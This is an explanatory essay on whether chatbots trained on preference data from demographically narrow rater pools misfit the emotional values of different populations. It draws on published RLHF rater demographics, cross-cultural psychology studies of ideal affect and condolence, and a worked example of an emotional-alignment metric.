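# Whether AI Trained Without Diverse Human Feedback Misfits the Emotional Values of Different Populations

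## How human feedback shapes a chatbot's emotional manner, and who gives it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time. People ask them for code and travel plans, but also for comfort, advice and encouragement. Their manner in these personal exchanges comes partly from human feedback. Developers pay people, called raters, to compare or score a model's answers, and then train the model towards the answers the raters preferred. If the raters come from a narrow range of groups, the model's answers may reflect their sense of what a grieving or frightened person ought to hear. The model would then fit badly with the emotional values of other populations, meaning what people consider good or fitting to feel, show and receive from others in an emotional situation.

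Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has died. The chatbot might try to cheer her up by reminding her of the good years and promising that the pain will ease. It might dwell on the sadness and invite her to talk about him. It might offer religious comfort, perhaps a prayer, or practical help, such as whom to call tonight and what a funeral director will need to know. Each of these replies would be exactly right for some mourners, but others would find it glib, morbid, presumptuous or cold. The woman has not mentioned her faith, her country or what she wants from the reply. A real reply usually mixes several of these approaches, but training has largely determined which comes first and how much of each to include before she writes.

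### How training settles the reply

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the developers of six model families have published about their methods, describes the result as a fluent next-word predictor that developers must then optimize to follow instructions. The web contains condolence notes, grief forums, sermons and funeral checklists, so a pretrained model can continue the woman's message in any of the four ways, and is more likely to choose those that were common in its training text. It could also continue her message as the first line of a novel instead of replying to her.

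Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down by training a model to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. If a contractor answered a bereaved user with "I'm so sorry for your loss" and a gentle question, the model would be trained to imitate that reply. Such messages were probably rare. Among the prompts for the next stage of training, 45.6 percent asked the model to generate text and 8.4 percent were chat, and none of the team's ten categories was for emotional support.

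In that next stage the contractors supplied preference data, records of which answers they liked better. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers without ties yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and to save money the team had only one contractor make most comparisons. If the woman's message had been among the prompts, one person's idea of a good condolence could have decided all 36. Another person might well have ranked the answers differently, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

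*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a conversational version of the method used by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Raters wrote their own messages, received two candidate answers at each turn and picked one. Their instructions said that if a rater describes a difficult personal situation, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding", while if the request is practical, the model should be concise and skip irrelevant questions. The bereaved woman's message arguably fits both descriptions. The published excerpts don't specify what empathy sounds like or whether it can take the form of a prayer, so raters must decide. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to favor the answer they would prefer to get from a customer assistant working on the task, and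 few people expect a customer assistant to pray with them.

Developers use the preference data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly raters would score an answer to a given message. How it makes that prediction matters a good deal when raters disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then answers a further set of prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers while keeping it close to where it started. No person rates these answers. The reward model applies its estimate of the raters' taste to situations they never saw. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as the other popular approach. DPO trains the chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a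 separate reward model. Both are forms of preference training, and under both the woman gets more of the kinds of answers the raters preferred.

Training on human feedback may sometimes exaggerate the raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward humility about what a model can know, and InstructGPT came to hedge even on simple questions. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned the contractors' preference for hedging and passed it on. An emotional habit could presumably spread in the same way, so that a few dozen raters' mild preference for reassurance leads a chatbot to reassure everyone.

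Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes its trained model's reply to a user who feels depressed and asks what to do. The researchers generated 17 replies and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle. It recommends professional help, sleep, exercise, supportive friends and family, meditation, uplifting reading and attention to the positive, and ends by saying that the model truly cares and wants to see the person happy. LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, had answered the same question by suggesting a stand-up comedy show. Neither answer includes a question about what has happened or any mention of faith. The Anthropic answer is warm, hopeful and quick to recommend a therapist, but a single sample cannot separate the raters' influence on this style from that of the web text or the instructions.

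AI models now supply some of the material for this stage, alongside human raters. In one common form of AI feedback, developers write down principles for a model to follow, have it produce answers with and without them, and train on the contrast between the two. Chalkidis found that models were generating most of the training data by the time of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The reply to the woman then depends on who wrote the principles and on the tendencies of the model that applies them, which may have learned from human raters earlier.

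### Who the raters are

The most detailed tables of raters' backgrounds date from 2022 and cover raters for systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors. Anthropic surveyed around 30 "select" raters, who received the high-priority tasks, and a larger general pool, who worked mainly on red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful output.

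| | InstructGPT raters (19 replies) | Anthropic select raters (28) | Anthropic general raters (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 31.6% | 67.9% | 81.7% |
| Asian | 52.6% Southeast Asian, 5.3% East Asian | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| Black | 10.5% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15.8% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Under 35 | 73.7% | 46.4% | 25.2% |
| 65 or over | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| College degree or higher | 89.4% | 71.4% | 64.3% |

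Fewer than half of OpenAI's contractors replied to a demographic survey, so each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22 percent each, or four people each, and Americans 17 percent. The rest came from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe, so the early raters were not all Western. OpenAI's raters were young, highly educated, mostly English-speaking and looking for online contract work.

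OpenAI's raters had also passed a screening test. The company could not legally hire by demographic criteria, and it selected people partly for their agreement with its researchers when comparing answers and flagging sensitive speech. The soft cutoff was 75 percent agreement on each. An applicant from Dhaka whose rankings differed sharply from the researchers' would have had a poor chance of being hired. Including Bangladeshi raters therefore does not guarantee that the data reflects Bangladeshi emotional values. However, the test dealt largely with sensitive content, and it is unknown how far it selected for particular views on comfort and grief.

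Headcounts are also misleading because some raters contribute much more than others. About half of Anthropic's select raters, some fifteen people, came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, and about half came from the freelance site Upwork. Yet the Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a given week, because they opted in to more work and their pay rewarded quick conversations.

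Among the 324 American crowdworkers in a later Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 79 percent were White, close to the US census estimate of 75.8 percent, but 66 percent had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9 percent of the population. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that the 21 raters who answered its survey leaned White and American, and Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reported that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers.

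Neither OpenAI's table nor Anthropic's includes a question about religion, though religion matters for at least one of the four replies to the woman's message. Only two of the 162 respondents across the three groups were 65 or over, the age group most likely to have lost spouses and friends.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought a wider range of participants. They used Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant completed a survey, which let them describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and then held about six conversations with models from a set of 21. The participant opened each conversation with any message, received replies from up to four models, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation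 then continued with the highest-scoring model. Two conversations were on any topic, two were about something important to the participant, with religion and family among the suggestions, and two were about something controversial. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so a participant in mourning could have raised her father's death and judged the replies entirely by her own standards. Because each score is linked to a participant's profile, anyone can check whether, for example, religious participants scored replies differently.

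PRISM has limits for this purpose. The researchers instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for consolation. All the participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews White, Western and educated, partly because they included census-matched groups only for the United States and the United Kingdom. Because PRISM is a research dataset, its participants show how much breadth a deliberate effort can achieve, but not who trained any commercial chatbot.

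### What developers disclose

There is much less documentation for more recent commercial systems. Chalkidis used ten questions to review the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, including one about how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. He found nothing about the backgrounds of the raters behind recent models.

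Companies differ in how much they disclose about their raters. OpenAI gave no further information about its raters after InstructGPT, up to and including GPT-5. Anthropic stated that several data-work platforms engage and manage the workers who pick preferred answers for Claude 3 and Claude 4, but it did not describe the workers. Google wrote of the first Gemini that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but it is unclear whether these included preference data. Meta described the reading and writing tests that Llama 2's contractors took, but not how many contractors there were or their demographics. The Gemma and Qwen documents mention human raters but give no details about them. OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain how they used human ratings to train GPT-5 and Claude 4, if they used them at all.

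Chalkidis suggests that developers' silence is due to commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing use of AI feedback. He also cites journalists' reports since 2023 that companies outsource rating work around the world, chiefly to the Global South. If those reports are representative, current raters may resemble the raters in OpenAI's tables more than those in Anthropic's 2022 tables. His survey ends in September 2025, so it does not cover later disclosures about the models of 2026.

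Ordinary users also rate answers. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two replies and asks which is better. They presume that the choice is used to train a later reward model. The raters are ChatGPT users who choose to answer, and the documents that Chalkidis surveyed contain no demographic table for them. Anonymous votes have been used since the method began. Anthropic first trained its early reward models on comparisons drawn from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using up-votes in place of raters' judgments.

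Specialists appear in the same documents mainly as reviewers and testers. Google, for instance, mentions outside expertise in connection with its impact assessments for Gemini 1.5. No developer in Chalkidis's catalog of hiring practices names clinicians, chaplains or grief counselors among the people who rate answers.

### The argument and its second premise

With the training stages and the raters in view, the worry about the woman's reply can take the form of an argument:

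1. Populations differ in their emotional values.
2. The people who rate AI answers over-represent some populations.
3. Raters' backgrounds change the model's emotional choices.
4. No other source, such as web text, written principles or the advice of clinicians, makes up the difference.

Conclusion: the model misfits the populations left out, in the sense that a gap opens between its emotional choices and their emotional values.

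Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, they support the conclusion only if the rater pool is unrepresentative in traits linked to emotional values. If those values vary mostly with religion, but the pool is skewed mostly in schooling, there may be little misfit unless schooling and religion are correlated. For premise 3 to support the conclusion, raters must move the model towards their own group's values, not just change it in some way.

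The concern that a model's raters may not represent the people it affects predates its application to emotional values. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper from OpenAI, said that on tasks where people may disagree about the right behavior, the raters should include members of the groups the model will affect. In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues answered that they were aligning to their contractors, to themselves because they wrote the instructions, and to the customers whose prompts they used. Those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

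The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) argued in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* that humans are not aligned with one another at any level above the individual, which makes alignment with "humans in general" very hard to achieve. One of his examples is a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Some readers replied that agreement on the large matters is enough, since nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. That is a reasonable answer to fears of catastrophe, but it helps much less with a chatbot's emotional manner. Nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot should be kind to a woman whose father has died, but they would disagree about what form that kindness should take.

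Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, separate two questions that the slogan "aligned with whom?" tends to conflate: what a model should do about human disagreement, and whose judgments define success. Those judgments might be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Premise 2 requires specifying which, because raters can only over-represent a group relative to some reference population, and the early papers used different ones. Google's researchers compared their raters with the product's users, Anthropic's compared theirs with the US census, and OpenAI's considered everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. A rater pool that matched the US census perfectly would still be badly unrepresentative of the Philippines, and one that matched current users would leave out people who avoid chatbots,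 some of them perhaps because the chatbots suit them poorly.

For the systems of 2020 to 2022, premise 2 holds on any of these comparisons, at least for age or education. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's InstructGPT, called their own contractors "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the models would reach. The evidence is mixed for ethnicity and nationality, since InstructGPT's contractors were more often Asian than White and Anthropic's raters were overwhelmingly White. The over-represented populations therefore depend on the company and the year, so anyone who predicts a misfit for a particular population has to specify the model.

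The evidence that current systems learn from unrepresentative raters is indirect. A developer that doesn't describe its raters may still have representative ones, but it can't show this without describing them. PRISM gives some reason to expect a skew. Kirk and colleagues sought a broad sample by running 33 separate country studies with quotas for each region and balancing the sexes where they could. Their sample was still skewed, partly because of the census groups they chose and partly because Prolific's workers outside the US and UK are concentrated in Europe and North America. A company that hires through similar channels, in English, and screens for agreement with its own staff would probably do worse. One that recruits in dozens of languages might do much better. An outsider could not tell these two companies apart from the documents Chalkidis examined.

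Even the good demographic tables record raters' ethnicity, education and age, but not their emotional values. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published table includes a question about what raters would want to hear if a parent died. A pool that is younger and more educated than the population could still contain the usual range of views on grief, and a pool that matches the census on every line could lack that range, because people who seek out crowdwork and pass the screening may differ from their neighbors. Whether a demographically skewed pool is also emotionally skewed depends on how closely emotional values vary with country, age, schooling and faith.

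## What emotional values are and how they differ between populations

Emotional values are what a person finds good or fitting to feel, to show and to receive from others. A person can find an emotion good but not fitting. For example, a man may want to feel angry at his father's doctors but think anger is out of place at the funeral. These values can also differ between feeling, showing and receiving. Someone may welcome grief in private, hide it from colleagues and want friends to say nothing about it. A full account would therefore cover whether a person finds an emotion good and whether they find it fitting, each for feeling, showing and receiving. Most studies measure one or two of these six things.

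Suppose Marta, the bereaved woman from the earlier example, has a sister called Ines. They agree that their father died of heart failure, that the hospital did what it could, that therapy helps many people and that he is now with God. Each tells a chatbot that he has died. Marta wants the reply to focus on her sadness and ask about him, while Ines wants to hear that he had a long and happy life. Any single reply will probably suit one of them better, but a developer who only compared the chatbot's views on medicine and religion with theirs would conclude that it serves both sisters equally well.

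A chatbot could detect the grief in both messages perfectly and still not know how to answer. Knowing how sad each sister feels wouldn't help much either, since they may be equally sad but want to feel different amounts of sadness. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, pooled questionnaires that asked people how much they felt various states and how much they would ideally like to feel them. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.27 for feeling sad, lonely and unhappy, and 0.28 for calm, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

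Emotional values also differ from emotional needs, which are what would help a person whether or not she prefers it at the time. Ines might cope better next month if somebody let her cry tonight, or she might need cheerful company instead. Her preference is some evidence of what she needs, but it isn't conclusive.

### What people want to feel

The largest body of evidence concerns ideal affect, the emotional states a person would like to feel. In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006) proposed that culture shapes how people want to feel more than how they do feel. They reasoned that European Americans should value excitement because American culture encourages people to influence their surroundings, which takes energy. East Asians should value calm because their cultures encourage people to adjust to those around them, which takes attention. Their second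 study supported this for European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. Ideal affect correlated at no more than about 0.5 with how people thought they should feel, so it measures which emotions people consider good to feel but not which they consider fitting.

The 2025 meta-analysis tested the theory on 31,034 people from 124 datasets collected between 2002 and 2023. Most participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would ideally like to feel each state, on average or over a typical week. The main comparison covered 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians. People in some cultures favor the middle of a rating scale and people in others favor the ends, so the researchers rescaled each person's ratings around that person's own average.

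They reported gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The last column below converts each *d* into the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the other, assuming scores in both groups follow bell curves with equal spread. If the group averages were equal, that chance would be 50 percent.

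| States people would like to feel | Higher-scoring group | Gap (*d*) | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | European Americans over East Asians | 0.32 | 59% |
| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | European Americans over East Asians | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | East Asians over European Americans | 0.51 | 64% |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | East Asians over European Americans | 0.22 | 56% |
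| Positive states minus negative states | European Americans over East Asians | 0.48 | 63% |
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | South Koreans over Japanese | 0.85 | 73% |

European Americans still want excitement more than East Asians do, but the difference in calm has reversed, and European Americans now want slightly more of that too. Their ratings of calm rose by about 0.009 points per year, or almost a fifth of a point over two decades. Tsai and colleagues suggest that stressful national events or the spread of meditation may be responsible. Both groups want calm more than excitement, so the popular contrast between excitable Americans and serene East Asians was always a matter of degree and is now partly wrong.

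For condolence, the more important difference is how strongly each group prefers positive states to negative ones. European Americans want to maximize pleasant states and minimize unpleasant ones more than East Asians do, which suggests that a relentlessly encouraging chatbot would suit European Americans better. But East Asians don't want to feel bad either. They rated negative states far below their own average, though not as far below as European Americans did. The largest gap between the two groups was for feeling dull, sleepy and sluggish, which is not what people usually mean by mourning.

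The measurement is good but imperfect. Only five of the questionnaire's sixteen scales passed the strictest test for comparing averages across cultures, though the main pattern was similar with raw and rescaled scores. About 61 percent of the participants came from university samples, and their average age was 26. The only African data came from 208 people in Ghana. The published breakdown by country lists neither the Philippines nor Bangladesh, the two most common nationalities among the InstructGPT raters.

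Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues covered a wider range of emotions in *Desired Emotions Across Cultures* (2016). They asked 2,328 people, in eight samples from different regions of the world, what they valued in life and which emotions they wanted to feel. People who valued benevolence wanted more empathy and compassion, people who valued power wanted more anger and pride, and people who valued tradition wanted more calm and less fear. Because these links held across the samples, a person's general values may predict their emotional values even when their nationality doesn't. Two devout traditionalists in different countries could want more similar replies from a chatbot than two neighbors with different values would.

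### What people show

A chatbot's reply also displays emotion, so standards for showing emotion matter too. Senft, Campos and colleagues (2021) came close to measuring these standards directly in *Who Emphasizes Positivity?*, which asked 1,561 college students in the United States, of Latino, Asian and European heritage, how desirable and how appropriate it is to experience and to express positive and negative emotions. Students of European heritage gave positive emotions the highest ratings on all of these measures, followed by Latino students and then Asian students. Latino students found negative emotions about as undesirable as European-heritage students did, but considered them less appropriate to feel.

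Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues (2024), in *Emotionally Expressive Interdependence in Latin America*, distinguished emotions by their effect on relationships. Socially engaging emotions, such as closeness, friendliness, guilt and shame, bind people together, while socially disengaging emotions, such as pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration, set a person apart. The 598 participants in the first of their two studies were 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Each read about four situations: doing well on a test, doing badly on a test, hearing good news about friends or family, and hearing bad news about them. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express twelve emotions, by face or gesture, when discussing it with people close to them.

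*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones overall, while European Americans did the reverse. Both groups expressed closeness and friendliness, which are engaging, more than pride and self-esteem, which are disengaging, and the gap was wider among Latin Americans. Both also expressed anger and frustration, which are disengaging, more than guilt and shame, which are engaging, and that gap was wider among European Americans. Latin Americans were more expressive in general, so their ratings were higher even for the disengaging emotions. The study later put the same questions to language models.

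Latin Americans expressed positive engaging emotions particularly when something bad had happened to other people. This situation, the closest to bereavement, produced one of the clearest contrasts. A Chilean who hears that a friend's father has died may respond with open affection, while an American who is just as sorry might show less of it.

Salvador and colleagues then compared European Americans with Colombians and Japanese. The Colombians resembled the Mexicans and Chileans. The Japanese expressed positive emotions less than either of the other groups, but guilt and shame more. Psychologists usually describe both Japan and Latin America as interdependent, meaning that people define themselves through their relationships, yet the two express it in nearly opposite ways. Liu, Espinosa and Salvador (2025) found a similar split between Chinese participants, who emphasized tangible reciprocity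 and respect for authority, and Chileans, who valued open expression of intimacy. A developer who added Chinese raters to represent "collectivist" users would therefore not be representing Chileans.

However, participants reported what they would do, and people sometimes show emotions they disapprove of. The American participants were also older, with an average age of 37, compared with 26 in Mexico and 24 in Chile, though the researchers found no systematic effect of age, social class or the region where participants grew up.

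Public writing can help check findings from questionnaires. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (Cho, Pang and colleagues, 2024) matched 2,191 American Twitter users with 2,191 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform, by age and gender. It scored each post for pleasantness and for arousal, from calm to agitated, by averaging scores for its words. Arousal rose with unpleasantness about 40 percent more steeply on Twitter than on Weibo, and with pleasantness about twice as steeply. This is consistent with Americans favoring more intense expression. But the Chinese word list gave words the scores of their English counterparts, even if Chinese readers find them calmer. The platforms also have different limits on post length.

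### What people want from others

Marta and Ines disagree about what they want to receive, and there is less evidence about this. The closest study is *Focusing on the Negative* (2014), in which Koopmann-Holm and Tsai found that American sympathy cards had less negative and more positive content than German ones. They also asked people to imagine that an acquaintance's father had died. Americans were less comfortable than Germans with focusing on the negative when offering sympathy, partly because they more strongly wanted to avoid negative feelings themselves. Tsai and colleagues cite more recent work in which Americans also wanted to avoid negative states more than Chinese participants did.

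This is almost the same as the sisters' disagreement, since Ines would probably like the American card and Marta the German one. It also complicates the worry about "Western" raters. Germans and White Americans would look the same in a table of raters' ethnicity, but a chatbot that learned condolence only from Americans might strike many Germans as too quick to cheer them up. Still, people buy sympathy cards for others, so the cards reflect what givers find fitting, and German mourners may want somewhat less gloomy cards than the ones they are sent.

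Cultures also differ in how readily people ask for comfort. In *Culture and Social Support* (2008), Kim, Sherman and Taylor reviewed evidence that Asians and Asian Americans are more reluctant than European Americans to ask explicitly for support from people close to them, because they worry more about the effect on the relationship. They are more likely to use, and to benefit from, support that doesn't require them to disclose their distress, such as spending time with people they love. A chatbot that answers every sad message by inviting the user to say more may not suit people who prefer this kind of support.

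It is less clear how far this finding applies to chatbots. A person who keeps quiet to avoid burdening her brother doesn't have that reason to hold back from a chatbot, and she might tell it more than she would tell anyone in her family. But she might still prefer a reply that doesn't dwell on her feelings.

Tsai and colleagues report studies that link people's ideal affect, meaning how they want to feel, to which physicians they choose and how they evaluate and respond to them. If that extends to chatbots, someone who wants to feel calm may trust a calm reply more. But Tsai and colleagues also describe experiments based on trust games, in which players decide how much money to give a partner. East Asians gave more to calm partners than to excited ones. European Americans gave equally to both, although they too reported wanting calm more than excitement. A designer who relies on a questionnaire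 about ideal affect can therefore misjudge which manner people will respond to.

### Shared emotions and misleading averages

Critics of premise 1, that populations differ in their emotional values, can point to how much of emotional life people share. For *Culture shapes how we feel, not how we express*, researchers recorded the faces of 7,633 people in 16 countries as they watched silent, emotionally evocative videos, and asked them what they felt. As the title indicates, culture affected their reported feelings but not their expressions. *Emotions and Culture*, a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, describes a study in which European American and Hmong American participants had similar bodily responses when they relived emotional episodes.

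Neither finding is much evidence about emotional values. Participants in the video study watched in private, with no audience to be polite to. Two people can cry in the same way at the same film but disagree about whether people should cry at work. The same textbook also describes display rules, each culture's standards for which emotions people may show and when.

Shared values are a more serious problem for the premise than shared facial expressions. Tsai (2013), in *Dynamics of Ideal Affect*, noted that across a number of diverse cultures most people want to feel more positive than negative, and better than they currently feel. *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions* compared how students in Hong Kong and the Netherlands perceived each emotion and how they thought their society regarded it. The two groups differed on every measure, but both thought their society valued the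 emotions that they perceived as more pleasant, more arousing and more social. No population in any of these studies wants coldness or misery from others. They differ in emphasis, such as how soon to mention the good years and whether affection should be open, so a misfit would be milder than if their values were opposed.

Emotional values also vary within each population. European Americans and East Asians differ on excitement by a *d* of 0.32, which means that, for groups of equal size, group membership accounts for only about 2.5 percent of the variation among individuals. Even the Korean-Japanese gap of 0.85 leaves about 85 percent of the variation within the two countries. In the study by Salvador and colleagues, individuals in all three countries spread their answers over most of the six-point scale, though the four different situations may account for some of that spread.

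Other characteristics can matter as much as ethnicity or nationality. In the meta-analysis, the wish for excitement was 0.006 of a point lower for each additional year of age. A fifty-year age difference therefore corresponds to 0.3 of a point, or a little over a third of a standard deviation, which is about the gap between European Americans and East Asians. The researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so this may reflect differences between generations rather than changes as people age. The gap between women and men in wanting calm was as large as the gap between European Americans and East Asians. Social class mattered less. The wish for calm was only about 0.15 of a point lower at the highest of five self-rated income levels than at the lowest.

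These figures imply that a skew in age may matter as much as a skew in ethnicity for the rater pools of 2020 to 2022, which seem to have included hardly anyone over 65. The over-representation of graduates may matter less, although self-rated income is a poor proxy for education. The effect of religion is harder to judge. Tsai and colleagues cite earlier work in which Christianity emphasized excited states more than Buddhism did, and they suggest this as one reason why South Koreans value excitement more than Japanese people do. It is hard to tell from this whether a grieving person would like a prayer.

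Broad regional labels are particularly unreliable. The gap between South Korea and Japan is more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole, so East Asian raters are poor substitutes for one another. Scholars disagree on how to describe Latin America. Science News' *Latin America defies cultural theories based on East-West comparisons* (2023) reports that one team considers Latin Americans independent in thought and behavior despite their nations' collectivist scores, while Salvador and her colleagues consider them interdependent in their own way. Averages may also describe some populations better than others. Smith and colleagues found that a simple contrast between individualism and collectivism doesn't fully explain how closely people keep to their culture's usual emotions (*Which Cultural Dimensions Predict Variations in Emotional Conformity?*, 2025).

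Nationality may predict so little partly because it stands in for what people are trying to do when they deal with others. In a survey and three experiments, Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) traced differences in ideal affect, both within and between American and Chinese settings, to whether people were trying to influence others or adjust to them. The same woman may want to feel different things when rallying her staff and when comforting her mother. If so, knowing what a user is trying to do would help a chatbot more than knowing where she lives.

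None of this refutes premise 1, because the premise is about populations, and a chatbot serves whole populations with much the same default manner. Small differences in averages can produce large differences in how many people are badly served. Suppose that 10 percent of European Americans want so little positivity that a cheerful reply annoys them. If East Asians' preferences follow the same bell curve, shifted 0.48 standard deviations toward less positivity, the same reply would annoy about 21 percent of them. Most East Asians would still be content with it, but the share who disliked it would be about twice as large. These figures don't show what any individual wants, so a chatbot that switched to somber condolences on learning that a user was Japanese would often be wrong.

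The premise that emotional values differ between populations is therefore true but modest, and the support for it varies by value. It is well supported for how much people want to feel excitement and how far they want pleasant feelings to outweigh unpleasant ones, at least among European Americans and East Asians. For calm, it no longer holds in its original form. There is good evidence that Latin Americans, European Americans and Japanese differ on showing emotion, but it comes from fewer studies and mostly from what people say they would do. The support is weakest for what people want to receive from others, which matters most for a chatbot's reply. The evidence from sympathy cards and reluctance to seek help is suggestive, but it does not show what a bereaved person in Manila or Dhaka would want to read after telling a chatbot that her father has died.

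## Comparing a model's emotions with a population's

To find out whether a chatbot misfits a population's emotional values, researchers have to compare its emotional choices with data from people, because populations can differ in their values without the chatbot misfitting any of them. Researchers have made this comparison using tweets, questionnaires, short scenarios and news headlines. They usually call what they measure alignment, but they use the word for three different abilities.

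A model can speak like a group, producing text with emotions similar to those in the group's own text. It can predict what members would feel or show in a given situation. Or it can give members the kind of reply they value. Suppose mourners in Marta's town often write bitterly about the local hospital. A chatbot that speaks like them would write bitterly too, and one that predicts their emotions would predict that Marta is bitter. One that gives them what they value might be gentle, or might find her the number of the complaints office. The claim that a chatbot misfits Marta's town is about whether it gives people there the kind of reply they value, but studies that compare models with populations mostly measure how well the models speak like a group or predict its emotions.

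### Speaking like a group

He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared language models with American Twitter users. They used about 9 million tweets on COVID-19 from 2020 and 2021, and about 12 million on abortion, mostly from 2022, the year the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. They classed each user as liberal or conservative by the news sites the user linked to. Then they had each of 36 language models write 2,000 tweets on each of the same topics, such as mask mandates and fetal rights. The models were of the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the results are dated.

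A classifier, a small language model trained to label emotions, scored tweets by people and models for eleven emotions, including anger, sadness, joy, love and optimism. The average scores for each side's tweets on a topic form its emotional profile, which gives the share of each emotion. Affective alignment is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two profiles. It is 1 if the profiles are identical and 0 if they have no emotion in common.

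Suppose that people's tweets about a hospital closure are 50 percent sad and 50 percent hopeful, while a model's are 10 percent sad and 90 percent hopeful. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the two profiles, which gives 30 percent sad and 70 percent hopeful.
2. Measure how far each profile is from that average. Multiply each share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the average share, and add up the results. For people this is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7), or about 0.126. For the model it is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7), or about 0.168.
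3. Take the mean of those two numbers, 0.147, and then its square root, 0.383. This is the Jensen-Shannon distance.
4. Subtract it from 1. The alignment is about 0.62.

In symbols, P is the people's profile on a topic, Q is the model's, M is the average of the two, KL is the quantity from step 2, and n is the number of topics:

alignment = (1/n) × Σ [1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))]

A model whose tweets were 90 percent sad and 10 percent hopeful would also score 0.62. We can't use this score to tell a mostly cheerful model from a mostly gloomy one, although a bereaved reader would notice the difference at once.

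The score also depends on technical choices. With natural logarithms, the same example would score 0.68. He and colleagues also adjust the profiles so that swapping joy for love counts as a smaller difference than swapping joy for sadness. They take the similarities from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. If "hopeful" counts as optimism, the adjustment raises the example's score to about 0.77. Some of the wheel's placements are odd, such as putting anger closer to optimism than to sadness.

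To interpret a score of 0.62, He and colleagues used the similarity between liberals' and conservatives' tweets as a baseline. Nearly all the models scored below this baseline with both groups, so a typical model's tweets were less similar in emotion to liberals' tweets than conservatives' tweets were. Every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives on COVID-19, but the models had no significant lean on abortion. The researchers suspect that this difference comes from pretraining, since people argued about COVID-19 largely on social media, where liberals dominate, but had argued about abortion in many other places for decades.

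For example, tweets about mask mandates by GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 contained much less anger and disgust than people's tweets, and much more optimism. He and colleagues suggest that developers, worried about risks, had trained the models to be relentlessly optimistic.

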